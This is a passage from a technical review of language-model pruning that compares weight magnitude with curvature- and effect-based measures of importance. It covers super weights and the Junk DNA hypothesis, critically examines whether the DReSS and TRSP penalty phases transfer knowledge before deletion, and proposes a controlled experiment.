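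They chose the step size using the same Wikipedia data on which they measured perplexity, which favours their method. But their method also had the highest mean zero-shot accuracy, at 45.8 per cent, compared with 43.4 for *AlphaPruning* and 35.3 for uniform pruning. Since OWL and *AlphaPruning* also tend to prune early layers less, much of their benefit may come from that pattern and not from what they measure about individual layers. The pattern is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' zero-shot tests, in which LLaMA2-7B did worse with only its last layer pruned than with only its first pruned. A layer's sensitivity when pruned alone may not reliably predict how much it can lose when all the layers are pruned together.

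Recovery training removes most of the perplexity difference between sparsity allocations. Lu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 70 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT and then trained small LoRA updates on web text. Before this training, perplexity was 26.30 with uniform sparsity and 18.54 with their allocation method. Afterwards, it was 11.21 and 10.95 respectively.

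## Whether large weights are the important ones

Layer statistics do not reliably predict how much pruning a layer can tolerate. A short calculation shows when the size of a single weight more reliably indicates its importance.

### The cost of deleting one weight

Moving a weight $w$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\delta + \tfrac12 H\delta^2,$$

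where $H$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so only the second term remains. Deleting the weight means setting $\delta = -w$, which costs

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac12 H w^2 .$$

LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced this score in 1990 under the name Optimal Brain Damage. Two weights show how it can disagree with magnitude:

| Weight | Curvature | Cost of deletion |
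|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If a weight's importance is estimated as its square times the curvature of the loss, a weight a tenth the size of another needs over a hundred times the curvature to matter more. With a thousand times the curvature, it matters ten times as much. Differences this large occur in language models. In a linear layer trained on squared error, a weight's curvature is proportional to the mean square of its input, so an input a hundred times larger than the rest gives its weights 10,000 times the curvature. Wanda's second factor, the norm of the input, is meant to capture this difference.

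*Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* (Li, Sattar and colleagues, 2020) compares the two scores in linear models and small networks. In a linear model with enough data, doubling an input halves its best weight and quadruples the curvature, so $Hw^2$ stays the same while the magnitude falls. Rescaling a neuron has the same effect. In the earlier one-neuron example, with loss $\tfrac12(wv-6)^2$, the curvature with respect to $w$ is $v^2$. Deleting $w$ therefore raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 \cdot 4 = 18$ when $w = 2$ and $v = 3$, and by $\tfrac12 \cdot 900 \cdot 0.04 = 18$ when $w = 0.2$ and $v = 30$. With some initialisations of two-layer ReLU networks, Li and colleagues found that smaller weights were more important, and magnitude pruning then failed badly.

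The two scores rank weights identically when all curvatures are equal. Magnitude is still a fair proxy if curvatures vary much less than squared magnitudes. That condition is more plausible within one matrix whose inputs have similar sizes than across a whole model.

The Optimal Brain Damage score treats each weight separately, but deleting several weights raises the loss by an amount that depends on how they interact. In the earlier two-weight model, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5. Deleting both raises it by 1.8 when their inputs overlap by 0.8, but by only 0.2 when the overlap is −0.8, because the contributions then mostly cancel. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that a quadratic describes the loss all the way to $w = 0$.

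### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, compared weight magnitude with direct measures of importance. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. Because the model has no normalisation layers, an input token's direct effect on an output token's score is a fixed number, which they call a virtual weight. It is the product of the input token's embedding and the output token's unembedding vector.

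The feed-forward block is harder to describe this way, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates the block using features, most of which are inactive at any moment and which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. With 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and four attention heads, the virtual weights are as follows:

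| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output score | 16.8 |
| Token or position to output score, through attention | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Token or position to token or position, setting attention | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million connections in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. They all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so training cannot set them independently. Some become large as a side effect of others that the model needs. When a virtual weight between interpretable units is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, Turner and colleagues call it an interference weight.

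They score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of output token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source (1 when an input token is present and 0 when it is absent), $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. This has the same form as Optimal Brain Damage, with the average in place of the curvature.

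Suppose a token makes up 1 per cent of the text. A virtual weight of 3 from that token to an output token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. A weight of 1 from the same token to an output token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of $8 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly 18,000 times as much.

A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed. A harmful weight has negative helpfulness, because removing it improves the model's predictions. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of importance, but a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its average takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens, but computed helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

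For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful because any effect it has takes probability away from the correct token, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and "T" does follow "IN" more often than "E" does.

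Large virtual weights are sometimes very helpful, as in a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights are to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. In contrast, the largest positive direct weights into a feature for line breaks in code come from positions in the text, but the position signal arriving through attention almost exactly offsets them. Together they act as a nearly constant bias, so the size of the direct weights is a misleading guide to what activates the feature.

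Helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude across the model, and effectiveness separates them better than magnitude does. Weights with low effectiveness barely affect the loss, those in the middle include both kinds, and the most effective are all helpful in a sample of 1,111. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

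Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, lowest first. The unpruned model's loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or a perplexity of about 29.4.

| Share removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 29.4 |
| 70% | 0.011 | 29.7 |
| 85% | 0.070 | 31.5 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much worse than ranking them by effectiveness at every level of sparsity. The same was true within each family of connections, except for negative weights from features to output scores. Even ranking by effectiveness left the model badly damaged when only 1 per cent of the virtual weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters.

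Helpfulness is also concentrated in a small share of the weights. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, but about 2.4 per cent accounted for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent accounted for 99 per cent. If the sample is representative, that 13.6 per cent corresponds to about 45 million weights in the full model, which is too many to read one by one even though the model is tiny.

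The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary pruning. The model has one layer, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Virtual weights are products of matrices, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the actual parameters. Each parameter contributes to many virtual weights, some helpful and some harmful. The results show that magnitude can be a poor guide to importance even when the meaning of each connection is fairly clear, but they do not measure how poor a guide it is for the parameters of a large model.

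### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Some large language models depend heavily on a few unusually large parameters. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing one weight in an early down matrix ruined LLaMA-7B. They then kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others:

| LLaMA-7B | Mean zero-shot accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
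|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |

Some of the 7,000 were larger than the super weight, but the super weight has a greater effect because it multiplies the unusually large output of one neuron in that layer. This produces an enormous value at one coordinate of the residual stream, which persists through the remaining layers whatever the prompt. Restoring that value after removing the super weight recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas.

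Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of a down matrix. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight's row and column. The team found at most six super weights in any model they examined.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested ten models. In five they zeroed the weights that the 2024 study had listed, and in the other five they zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices. These are two models from each group:

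| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 listed super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 listed super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest weights | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 largest weights | 12.21 | 12.21 |

The listed weights were critical in all five models, while removing the largest weights had no measurable effect in any of the other five. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that super weights may not exist in every language model, but the results from the second five models cannot establish this, because they chose those weights by size and not by activation spikes. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used spikes to identify four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, all attached to the same neuron. The model produced gibberish without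 them. Their evidence is sample output, and their tables list the removed parts as "neurons", so they may have removed more than four weights. Still, the null result from removing that model's two largest weights seems to mean that those are not its super weights.

Not every model appears to have super weights. Mixture-of-experts models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found activation spikes in all four such models tested, but zeroing the associated weights stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text. Its three super weights lie in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified as critical. Removing those three of the model's 6,144 experts raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing randomly chosen experts raised it only to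 8.71.

A few parameters can also be critical without being unusually large. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply each weight by its gradient:

$$\text{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} .$$

This score is the first term of the formula at the start of this section, with $\delta = -\theta_i$. It is zero at a minimum of the loss, but a model is rarely at a minimum for any particular task. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 of the weights with extreme scores, or one weight in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. Zeroing the same number chosen by weight or gradient alone did far less damage. The pattern also held in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B with up to two weights per million removed.

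The score identifies sensitive weights but does not predict the effect of removing them. A strongly negative score implies that removing the weight should lower the loss, yet zeroing the weights with the most negative scores also made the models collapse. Removing a whole weight is evidently too large a change for a first-order estimate to be accurate.

A weight can also be essential to a model but a poor choice for fine-tuning. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only selected weights of OLMo-1B on a set of science questions, on which the original model scored 60.7 per cent. Training only the 4,096 largest weights reduced accuracy to 26.3 per cent, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down matrices raised accuracy to 64.2 per cent, although they ran this comparison only once.

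### Whether small weights matter for harder tasks

Many small weights can matter a lot together, even if each one matters little. If the loss has the same curvature for every weight and the weights do not interact, deleting a million weights of 0.001 raises the loss as much as deleting one weight of 1.

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, proposed that small weights hold knowledge that models need for difficult tasks. They removed the smallest weights from RoBERTa and from Vicuna-7B and 13B, then compared accuracy on easier and harder tasks. In one comparison, they made exam questions harder for Vicuna-7B by giving it fewer worked examples before each question, from five down to none. They could remove up to 14 per cent of its weights without losing accuracy when it had five examples, but not when it had none. In their other comparisons, the models also lost accuracy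 after fewer weights were removed when the task was harder.

They also tested whether fine-tuning could repair the damage, using four versions of RoBERTa:

- all weights present and trainable;
- small weights present but frozen;
- small weights removed permanently;
- small weights removed but allowed to grow back.

The two versions that kept the original small weights did better than the two that lost them. On several easier tasks, Yin and colleagues could freeze 90 per cent of the weights without losing accuracy, so the small weights' existing values mattered there, rather than the ability to adjust them. This is good evidence that those values were useful, but it doesn't show that the damage from losing them is irreversible. Fine-tuning on one task uses much less data than the original training, and longer general training might repair more of it.

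The link with difficulty is also less specific to weight size than the hypothesis suggests. Harder tasks may leave less room for error, so any damage affects them first. Pruning with SparseGPT and Wanda produced the same pattern, even though neither method chooses weights by size alone. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely, showed no clear pattern, so not every kind of compression has this effect. A better test would remove equal numbers of small, medium and large weights, match the overall rise in loss, and compare the harm to easy and hard tasks.

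More recent evidence makes it less likely that small weights are especially important for specialised knowledge. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features. Rarely active features survived pruning better than common ones under both magnitude pruning and Wanda. Wanda preserved features up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. However, the features that survived were no more important to the model's output than those that did not, so feature survival is only indirect evidence about capability.

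### What a map of magnitudes can show

A map of weight magnitudes by layer and matrix can sometimes rule out a large direct contribution. If a matrix $W$ receives an input $x$, deleting it changes its output by at most

$$\lVert Wx\rVert_2 \le \lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert x\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm. Suppose the norm is 0.5, inputs have length 2, and the matrix writes to a residual stream of length 100. Deleting the matrix then changes the stream by at most 1 per cent at that point, although later layers can amplify the change. This calculation needs the size of the inputs and of the residual stream as well as the weights. If every weight in the matrix is zero, no measurement is needed, because whatever the model can still do must come from other parameters.

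A large norm does not guarantee a minimum effect on the network's output. A matrix with a norm of 50 contributes nothing if its inputs never point in the directions it acts on. Its output may also cancel against another component's, as the position signals did in the one-layer transformer.

A weight's magnitude is also the same for every task, even though deleting the weight can harm one task far more than another. If the loss curvature for a weight of 1 is 10 on arithmetic and 0.01 on translation, deleting it raises the arithmetic loss by 5 and the translation loss by 0.005. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights selected for their role in harmful answers sharply reduced those answers, while removing random weights of matching magnitudes had almost no effect.

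A component can also work differently after pruning even if the map is unchanged. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to predict which of two people a sentence should name next. Removing the 30 per cent of neurons with the smallest magnitudes left all 26 heads in place with the same attention weights, and therefore the same magnitudes. But the heads that normally favour the correct name now favoured the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 17.7 per cent, well below chance. Perplexity was a poor indicator of this failure, at 74.6 compared with 140.1 for a model that had lost randomly chosen heads. Faumi found the reversal by measuring what each head contributed to the scores of the two names.

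## Penalising parts of a language model before removing them

Retraining a large language model after pruning takes a lot of compute. If a short training phase with a sparsity penalty could move capability out of the weights to be removed, engineers could delete those weights with little harm and skip most of the retraining. DReSS and TRSP, two methods from largely the same team, rely on this idea. Their papers claim this transfer more directly than any other work on language models discussed so far. DReSS penalises part of every layer, while TRSP penalises whole layers.

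### DReSS: narrowing the residual stream

*DReSS* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the same coordinates of the residual stream from every layer. Removing a quarter of them from LLaMA2-7B narrows the stream from 4,096 numbers per token to 3,072. Matrices that read from the stream lose the matching rows, and matrices that write to it lose the matching columns. These rows and columns are the method's channels. Every large matrix shrinks by a quarter, and the result runs as an ordinary, smaller model.

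Before deleting anything, they train the model on a little text with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\sum_i\Big(\lVert RW_Q^i\rVert + \lVert RW_K^i\rVert + \lVert RW_V^i\rVert + \lVert W_O^iR\rVert + \lVert RW_{\text{up}}^i\rVert + \lVert W_{\text{down}}^iR\rVert\Big) + \lambda\,\Omega .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss and $i$ indexes the layers. $R$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so $RW$ keeps only the chosen rows of a matrix $W$ and $WR$ keeps only the chosen columns. The last term, $\Omega$, applies the same penalty to the embedding and unembedding matrices and to the gains and offsets of the normalization layers. The penalty uses either L1 or L2 norms, taken column by column. As written, the L2 version sums unsquared norms, which makes it a form of group lasso. The two versions gave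 almost the same results.

The penalty covers both sides of each channel, the weights that write to a coordinate and the weights that read from it. These weights multiply each other, so if the penalty covered only one side, the other could grow to compensate. Feng and colleagues argue that both factors must be small for their product to be small, but one very small factor is enough if the other doesn't grow. An earlier version of the paper gave a simpler reason for deleting both sides. Once a writing column is zero, the matching reading row multiplies only zeros, so removing it changes nothing.

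The main experiments used 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens from the training portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and set $\lambda$ to 0.001. Three-quarters of the sequences were used for the penalty phase and the rest for an optional round of recovery training with LoRA after the deletion.

### What the penalty did to LLaMA2-7B

In most of the middle layers, the summed absolute value of the penalised weights fell to about 30 per cent of its original level during the penalty phase. The activations at the penalised coordinates shrank by a similar amount, while the unpenalised weights grew. Feng and colleagues read these changes as a sign that important information moved from the penalised channels to the others.

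The growth of the unpenalised weights is weak evidence for this, since ordinary training on the same text might also have enlarged them. The shrinking is harder to dismiss as mere rescaling, because the penalty covers both sides of each channel and the gains between them. But weights at 30 per cent of their former size may still do useful work, so the results after deletion matter more. With a quarter of the channels removed, these are the perplexities on WikiText-2's test text:

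| Treatment of LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.47 |
| Penalty, nothing deleted | 5.06 |
| Penalty, then deletion | 5.97 |
| Penalty, deletion, then recovery training | 5.86 |
| Deletion with no penalty | 22.38 |
| Deletion, then penalty | 11.45 |
| Penalty on all parameters, then deletion | 12.68 |

Deleting the channels after the penalty raised the loss by 0.17 nats (perplexity rose from 5.06 to 5.97), compared with 1.41 nats (from 5.47 to 22.38) without the penalty. The penalised channels therefore still contributed something, but far less than before the penalty. An earlier version of the paper lists 22.38 as the perplexity of the full method without its penalty, so that model may have scored this badly even with recovery training. The pattern was similar for LLaMA2-13B, whose perplexity was 4.88 originally, 5.39 after penalty and deletion, and 18.94 after deletion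 without the penalty.

The surviving parameters alone therefore predict Wikipedia text much better than they did in the original model. Transfer should produce this result, but so could the extra training these parameters had on Wikipedia text.

Feng and colleagues compared three choices of channels and obtained similar perplexities with all of them. The method evidently doesn't depend on finding channels that the model barely uses. Growing regularisation also worked on randomly chosen filters in image classifiers, so a penalty phase seems able to prepare a network to lose quite arbitrary parts.

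### Perplexity recovers more than accuracy

Results on other tests were less favourable. Mean accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science fell from 69.00 to 59.56 per cent after penalty and deletion, and recovery training raised it only to 61.54. After recovery training, accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, was 61.73 per cent, down from an original 75.99. Accuracy on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had fallen only from 69.06 to 66.49 per cent.

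Much of DReSS's lead in perplexity did not carry over to answering questions. At the same level of pruning, LLM Surgeon, which updates the remaining weights as it prunes, had a much worse perplexity of 7.38. Yet its mean accuracy was 59.42 per cent, almost the same as that of DReSS before recovery training.

Specialisation in Wikipedia text is one possible explanation, but results on other texts give it only partial support. Feng and colleagues ran the penalty phase on WikiText-2 and then measured perplexity on Alpaca (instructions with answers), the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) and C4 as well:

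| Channels removed | WikiText-2 | Alpaca | Penn Treebank | C4 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.25 | 7.92 | 7.26 | 69.00 |
| 10% | 5.54 | 5.29 | 8.06 | 7.34 | 65.96 |
| 20% | 5.63 | 5.37 | 8.29 | 7.79 | 64.09 |
| 30% | 7.39 | 7.32 | 9.13 | 8.46 | 59.69 |
| 50% | 13.77 | 12.59 | 18.85 | 15.18 | 50.54 |

At 20 per cent pruning, perplexity rose by 3 per cent on WikiText-2 and 7 per cent on C4, as one would expect if the model had adapted to Wikipedia. At 30 per cent the order reversed, with a rise of 35 per cent on WikiText-2 and 17 per cent on C4. The model therefore kept a general ability to predict text, not just Wikipedia articles. But accuracy had already fallen by 3 points at 10 per cent, where perplexity on all four texts had barely changed. The penalty phase preserved next-token prediction better than the abilities that these accuracy tests measure.

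### TRSP: making whole layers do less

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs*, remove entire layers instead of channels. They called the method ELDeR in an earlier version (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Removing layers saves more time. With a quarter of OPT-13B removed, the model generated text 1.31 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.16 times for DReSS.

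The first stage decides which layers to remove. It multiplies the output of each layer by a scale $s_i$, which starts at 1, and trains the scales with an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1\sum_i |s_i| .$$

Each round removes the layer with the smallest scale, and training starts again with the layers that remain. On the 32-layer LLaMA2-7B, eight rounds selected layers 3, 6, 9, 11, 13, 20, 23 and 29 for removal. Choosing all eight in a single round tended to pick neighbouring layers and gave a final perplexity of 9.26 instead of 7.08.

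A small scale may not mean that a layer contributes little. As the paper describes the method, $s_i$ multiplies the layer's whole output, which includes everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In a LLaMA model, the norm after the last layer cancels that layer's scale completely, so the penalty could shrink the scale without changing the model's output.

The second stage is the one that is meant to move knowledge. It trains the model with a penalty on the change that each selected layer makes to its input:

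$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_2\sum_{i\in P}\lVert X^i_{\text{out}} - X^i_{\text{in}}\rVert ,$$

where $P$ is the set of selected layers. If a layer's output equals its input, deleting it changes nothing. This penalty acts on activations, not directly on weights, so a layer can satisfy it while its weights stay large. A map of weight magnitudes could miss the change entirely.

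Both stages used the same 128 sequences from WikiText-2, and no recovery training followed. On LLaMA2-7B with a quarter of the layers removed, perplexity was 7.08 with the second penalty and 10.15 without it, and mean accuracy was 60.57 per cent with it and 54.36 per cent without it. On LLaMA2-13B, perplexity was 5.82 with the penalty and 9.47 without it.

TRSP also beat methods that used more text. ShortGPT, which removes layers whose output closely resembles their input, reached 8.89 on LLaMA2-7B after retraining on another 1,000 sequences. This counts against the idea that the amount of training text explains TRSP's advantage, although the two methods choose their layers differently and ShortGPT's retraining used only small LoRA updates.

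### What the similarity of inputs and outputs can show

As further evidence, Feng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output before and after the second stage. The similarity was already high in the penalised layers and rose further, while it fell in the unpenalised layers. They conclude that the penalised layers came to do less and the others more.

The rise in cosine similarity in the penalised layers is fairly good evidence for the first half of this. Shrinking the whole residual stream would also lower the penalty, but it would leave every cosine similarity the same, so the penalty must have done more than rescale the stream. A layer with high similarity may still be needed, though. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to its input and a third as long, the similarity between its input and output is about 0.95.

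The fall in similarity in the unpenalised layers is harder to interpret, because it could come partly from a decrease in the length of the residual stream vector, with no change in what those layers compute. Suppose a layer receives a vector of length 10 and adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.958. If earlier layers now add less to the stream, the input might have a length of only 8. Because the layer normalises its input, it could still add the same vector, and the similarity would fall to 0.936. Ablating the unpenalised layers before and after the penalty would show much more directly whether the model had come to depend on them more.

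### The missing control

Neither study reports results for a control model trained on the same text for as long, but without a penalty, and then stripped of the same parts. Without that comparison, the effect of the penalty can't be separated from the effect of extra training.

DReSS's results show that the extra training helps. The penalised model scored 5.06 before deletion, better than the original's 5.47, even though a quarter of its channels had shrunk severely. An earlier version of the paper also varied the amount of text. With 8,000 sequences for penalty and recovery together, the pruned model scored 5.43, better than the original despite missing a quarter of its channels. LLM Surgeon improved from 7.38 with 1,000 sequences to 5.56 with 8,000, and DReSS's lead over it fell from 1.52 to 0.13.

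These samples of Wikipedia text are also large. A thousand sequences contain about two million tokens, and WikiText-2's whole training set has about two million words, so eight thousand sequences must repeat much of it several times.

The penalty phase probably also involved substantial training. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At the listed rate of 0.00002, a weight of 0.02 would need about 700 steps to shrink to 30 per cent of its size. One pass through 750 sequences in batches of 64 takes only 12 steps, so either the model went through the text dozens of times or the penalty phase used a higher learning rate. Either way, the unpenalised weights could have adapted considerably to the text.

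Both studies varied the strength of the penalty, and their weakest settings come closest to the missing control. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B with a quarter of the channels or layers removed:

| Strength ($\lambda$ or $\lambda_2$) | DReSS | TRSP |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty phase | 22.38 | 10.15 |
| 0.00001 | 7.47 | 10.09 |
| 0.0001 | 6.04 | 8.35 |
| 0.001 | 5.86 | 7.08 |
| 0.01 | 6.12 | 8.52 |
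| 0.1 | 10.55 | 12.25 |

In the DReSS column, a penalty a hundred times weaker than the best one still lowered perplexity from 22.38 to 7.47, which is about four-fifths of the total reduction in loss. Feng and colleagues describe this penalty as too weak to shift important values effectively. If they are right, most of the benefit came from training on the text, including the recovery training that these scores reflect. In TRSP, by contrast, the weakest penalty made almost no difference, so the improvement from 10.09 to 7.08 seems to come from the penalty itself.

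Neither reading is secure. The two penalties measure different quantities, so 0.00001 may be negligible in one method and not in the other. The listed settings also include early stopping, which ends training once the loss stops improving. A run with a weak penalty has less to improve and may have ended sooner, in which case it also trained less on the text. Still, there is better evidence for TRSP that the penalty has an effect that training alone does not.

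DReSS's other comparisons do not supply the missing evidence. The model penalised after deletion scored 11.45, nearly twice the 5.97 of the one penalised before. The two appear to have had equal amounts of training, but the order of the steps may not be the only difference between them. The penalised channels no longer exist after deletion, and the paper does not explain which weights the later penalty covers. If it covers the surviving weights, it may itself do harm, as the score of 12.68 for penalising all parameters suggests.

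A further experiment kept the total at 1,000 sequences but moved some of them from the penalty phase to recovery training. Perplexity was 5.86 when three-quarters of the text was used before deletion, 6.73 with half and 8.62 with a quarter. Training was thus more effective before deletion than after it, though this could reflect other differences in the setup. Recovery training used LoRA with rank-32 updates, while the penalty phase appears to adjust all the weights. A shorter penalty phase also leaves the channels due for deletion larger.

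### Does a steady loss mean that knowledge moved?

Feng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that TRSP transfers knowledge between layers. The penalty pushes the selected layers towards passing their input on unchanged, while the language-modelling loss pushes the model to keep predicting well. During the second stage, the selected layers changed their input less and the language-modelling loss stayed nearly the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge, and that this knowledge must have moved to the remaining layers.

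This argument is reasonable for the text in the sample, because if a layer stops contributing and the loss stays the same, the rest of the model must be sufficient for that text. The layers were not already redundant before the penalty, since deleting them without it raised perplexity to 10.15. The argument would be stronger if the selected layers had stopped contributing altogether, but deleting them after the penalty still left perplexity at 7.08, compared with 5.47 for the original model.

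The conclusion applies only to abilities that help predict the sample, which is 128 sequences of Wikipedia text, or about 262,000 tokens. If a selected layer helps with both Wikipedia articles and long division, a decline in long division would not show up in the language-modelling loss, because the sample contains no long division.

A model would lose a skill that the sample text doesn't use, such as long division, at different stages under the two methods. DReSS penalises weights, which shrink whether or not the sample uses them, so the skill would fade during the penalty phase. TRSP penalises only the change that a layer makes to the sample text, so a layer could pass Wikipedia text on almost unchanged and still contribute to long division until it was deleted. Neither method would have trained the other layers to do long division.

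A model with billions of parameters can also partly memorise the sample's 128 sequences, which would keep the loss on them steady even if the model's general knowledge had declined. Loss on text held out from training would be a better measure, especially if that text included other kinds of writing.

Results with different samples confirm that the choice of text matters. With a quarter of LLaMA2-7B's layers removed, these are the perplexities on WikiText-2 when the 128 sequences came from each source:

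| Source of the 128 sequences | TRSP | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| WikiText-2 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| C4 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Penn Treebank | 11.7 | 12.4 |

TRSP did worse on WikiText-2 with sequences from the Penn Treebank than with a WikiText-2 sample and no second penalty. ShortGPT's results ranked the samples in the same order even though it uses no penalty, so part of the variation probably comes from which layers are selected with each sample. Alpaca worked slightly better than WikiText-2 itself, so similarity of subject matter does not fully explain the variation either. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) calls this dependence on the sample "calibration bias", treats it as a general problem for structured pruning, and aims to reduce it so that pruned models generalise better.

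The accuracy results also suggest that the transfer was incomplete. With TRSP, mean accuracy fell from 69.00 to 60.57 per cent on LLaMA2-7B. It fell much less on Llama-2-70B, from 76.57 to 74.32 per cent, possibly because a larger model has more spare capacity in its remaining layers.

### Newer methods and older models

TRSP is a later test of the same idea as DReSS, but it isn't independent because most of the team worked on both. A more recent paper, *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (2026), introduces GaugeLasso, which penalises channels throughout training instead of in a short phase before pruning. It uses a group lasso to remove channels, leaving a smaller dense model. One of the paper's test problems is polynomial long division with coefficients from a set of 31 numbers.

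GaugeLasso addresses the rescaling problem. When two groups of weights multiply each other, a penalty on the product of their norms does not stop their sizes from drifting apart, and the paper proves that every penalty that is an increasing function of this product is unstable. A penalty on the sum of the norms instead pulls the groups towards equal size, as L2 penalties on both weights did in the one-neuron example. Once the groups are balanced, the size of each no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, so it is a more consistent guide to the group's usefulness. DReSS also adds the norms of the two groups, so it should have a similar balancing effect, although a short penalty phase may end long before the groups are equal in size.

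*Small LLMs* (2026) uses the kind of control that DReSS and TRSP lack, comparing pruned models with randomly initialised ones trained on the same number of tokens. The pruned models did consistently better, but their advantage shrank as the share removed grew. The weights left after pruning therefore retain something useful that an equal amount of training does not replace. The study does not test whether a penalty before pruning would increase that advantage, but the same design could.

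The two transfer studies tested models that are now old, namely OPT (2022), LLaMA2 and Phi-2 (2023) and LLaMA3 (2024). On LLaMA3-8B, the newest, DReSS reduced mean accuracy from 75.62 to 69.80 per cent and TRSP to 68.44, so the methods do not fail on that generation. But neither study includes a mixture-of-experts model or measures mathematics, programming or long written answers, which are among the main uses of current models. Models trained on more text for their size may also have less spare capacity to compensate for deleted parts.

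### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test needs several copies of one model, with the same channels or layers removed from each. The copies that are trained should all get the same text in the same order for the same number of steps, with all weights trainable and no early stopping.

| Copy | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Deletion only | Delete the chosen parts |
| Ordinary training | Train without a penalty, then delete |
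| Targeted penalty | Train with a penalty on the chosen parts, then delete |
| Decoy penalty | Train with an equal penalty on other parts, then delete the chosen ones |
| Deletion first | Delete, then train without a penalty |

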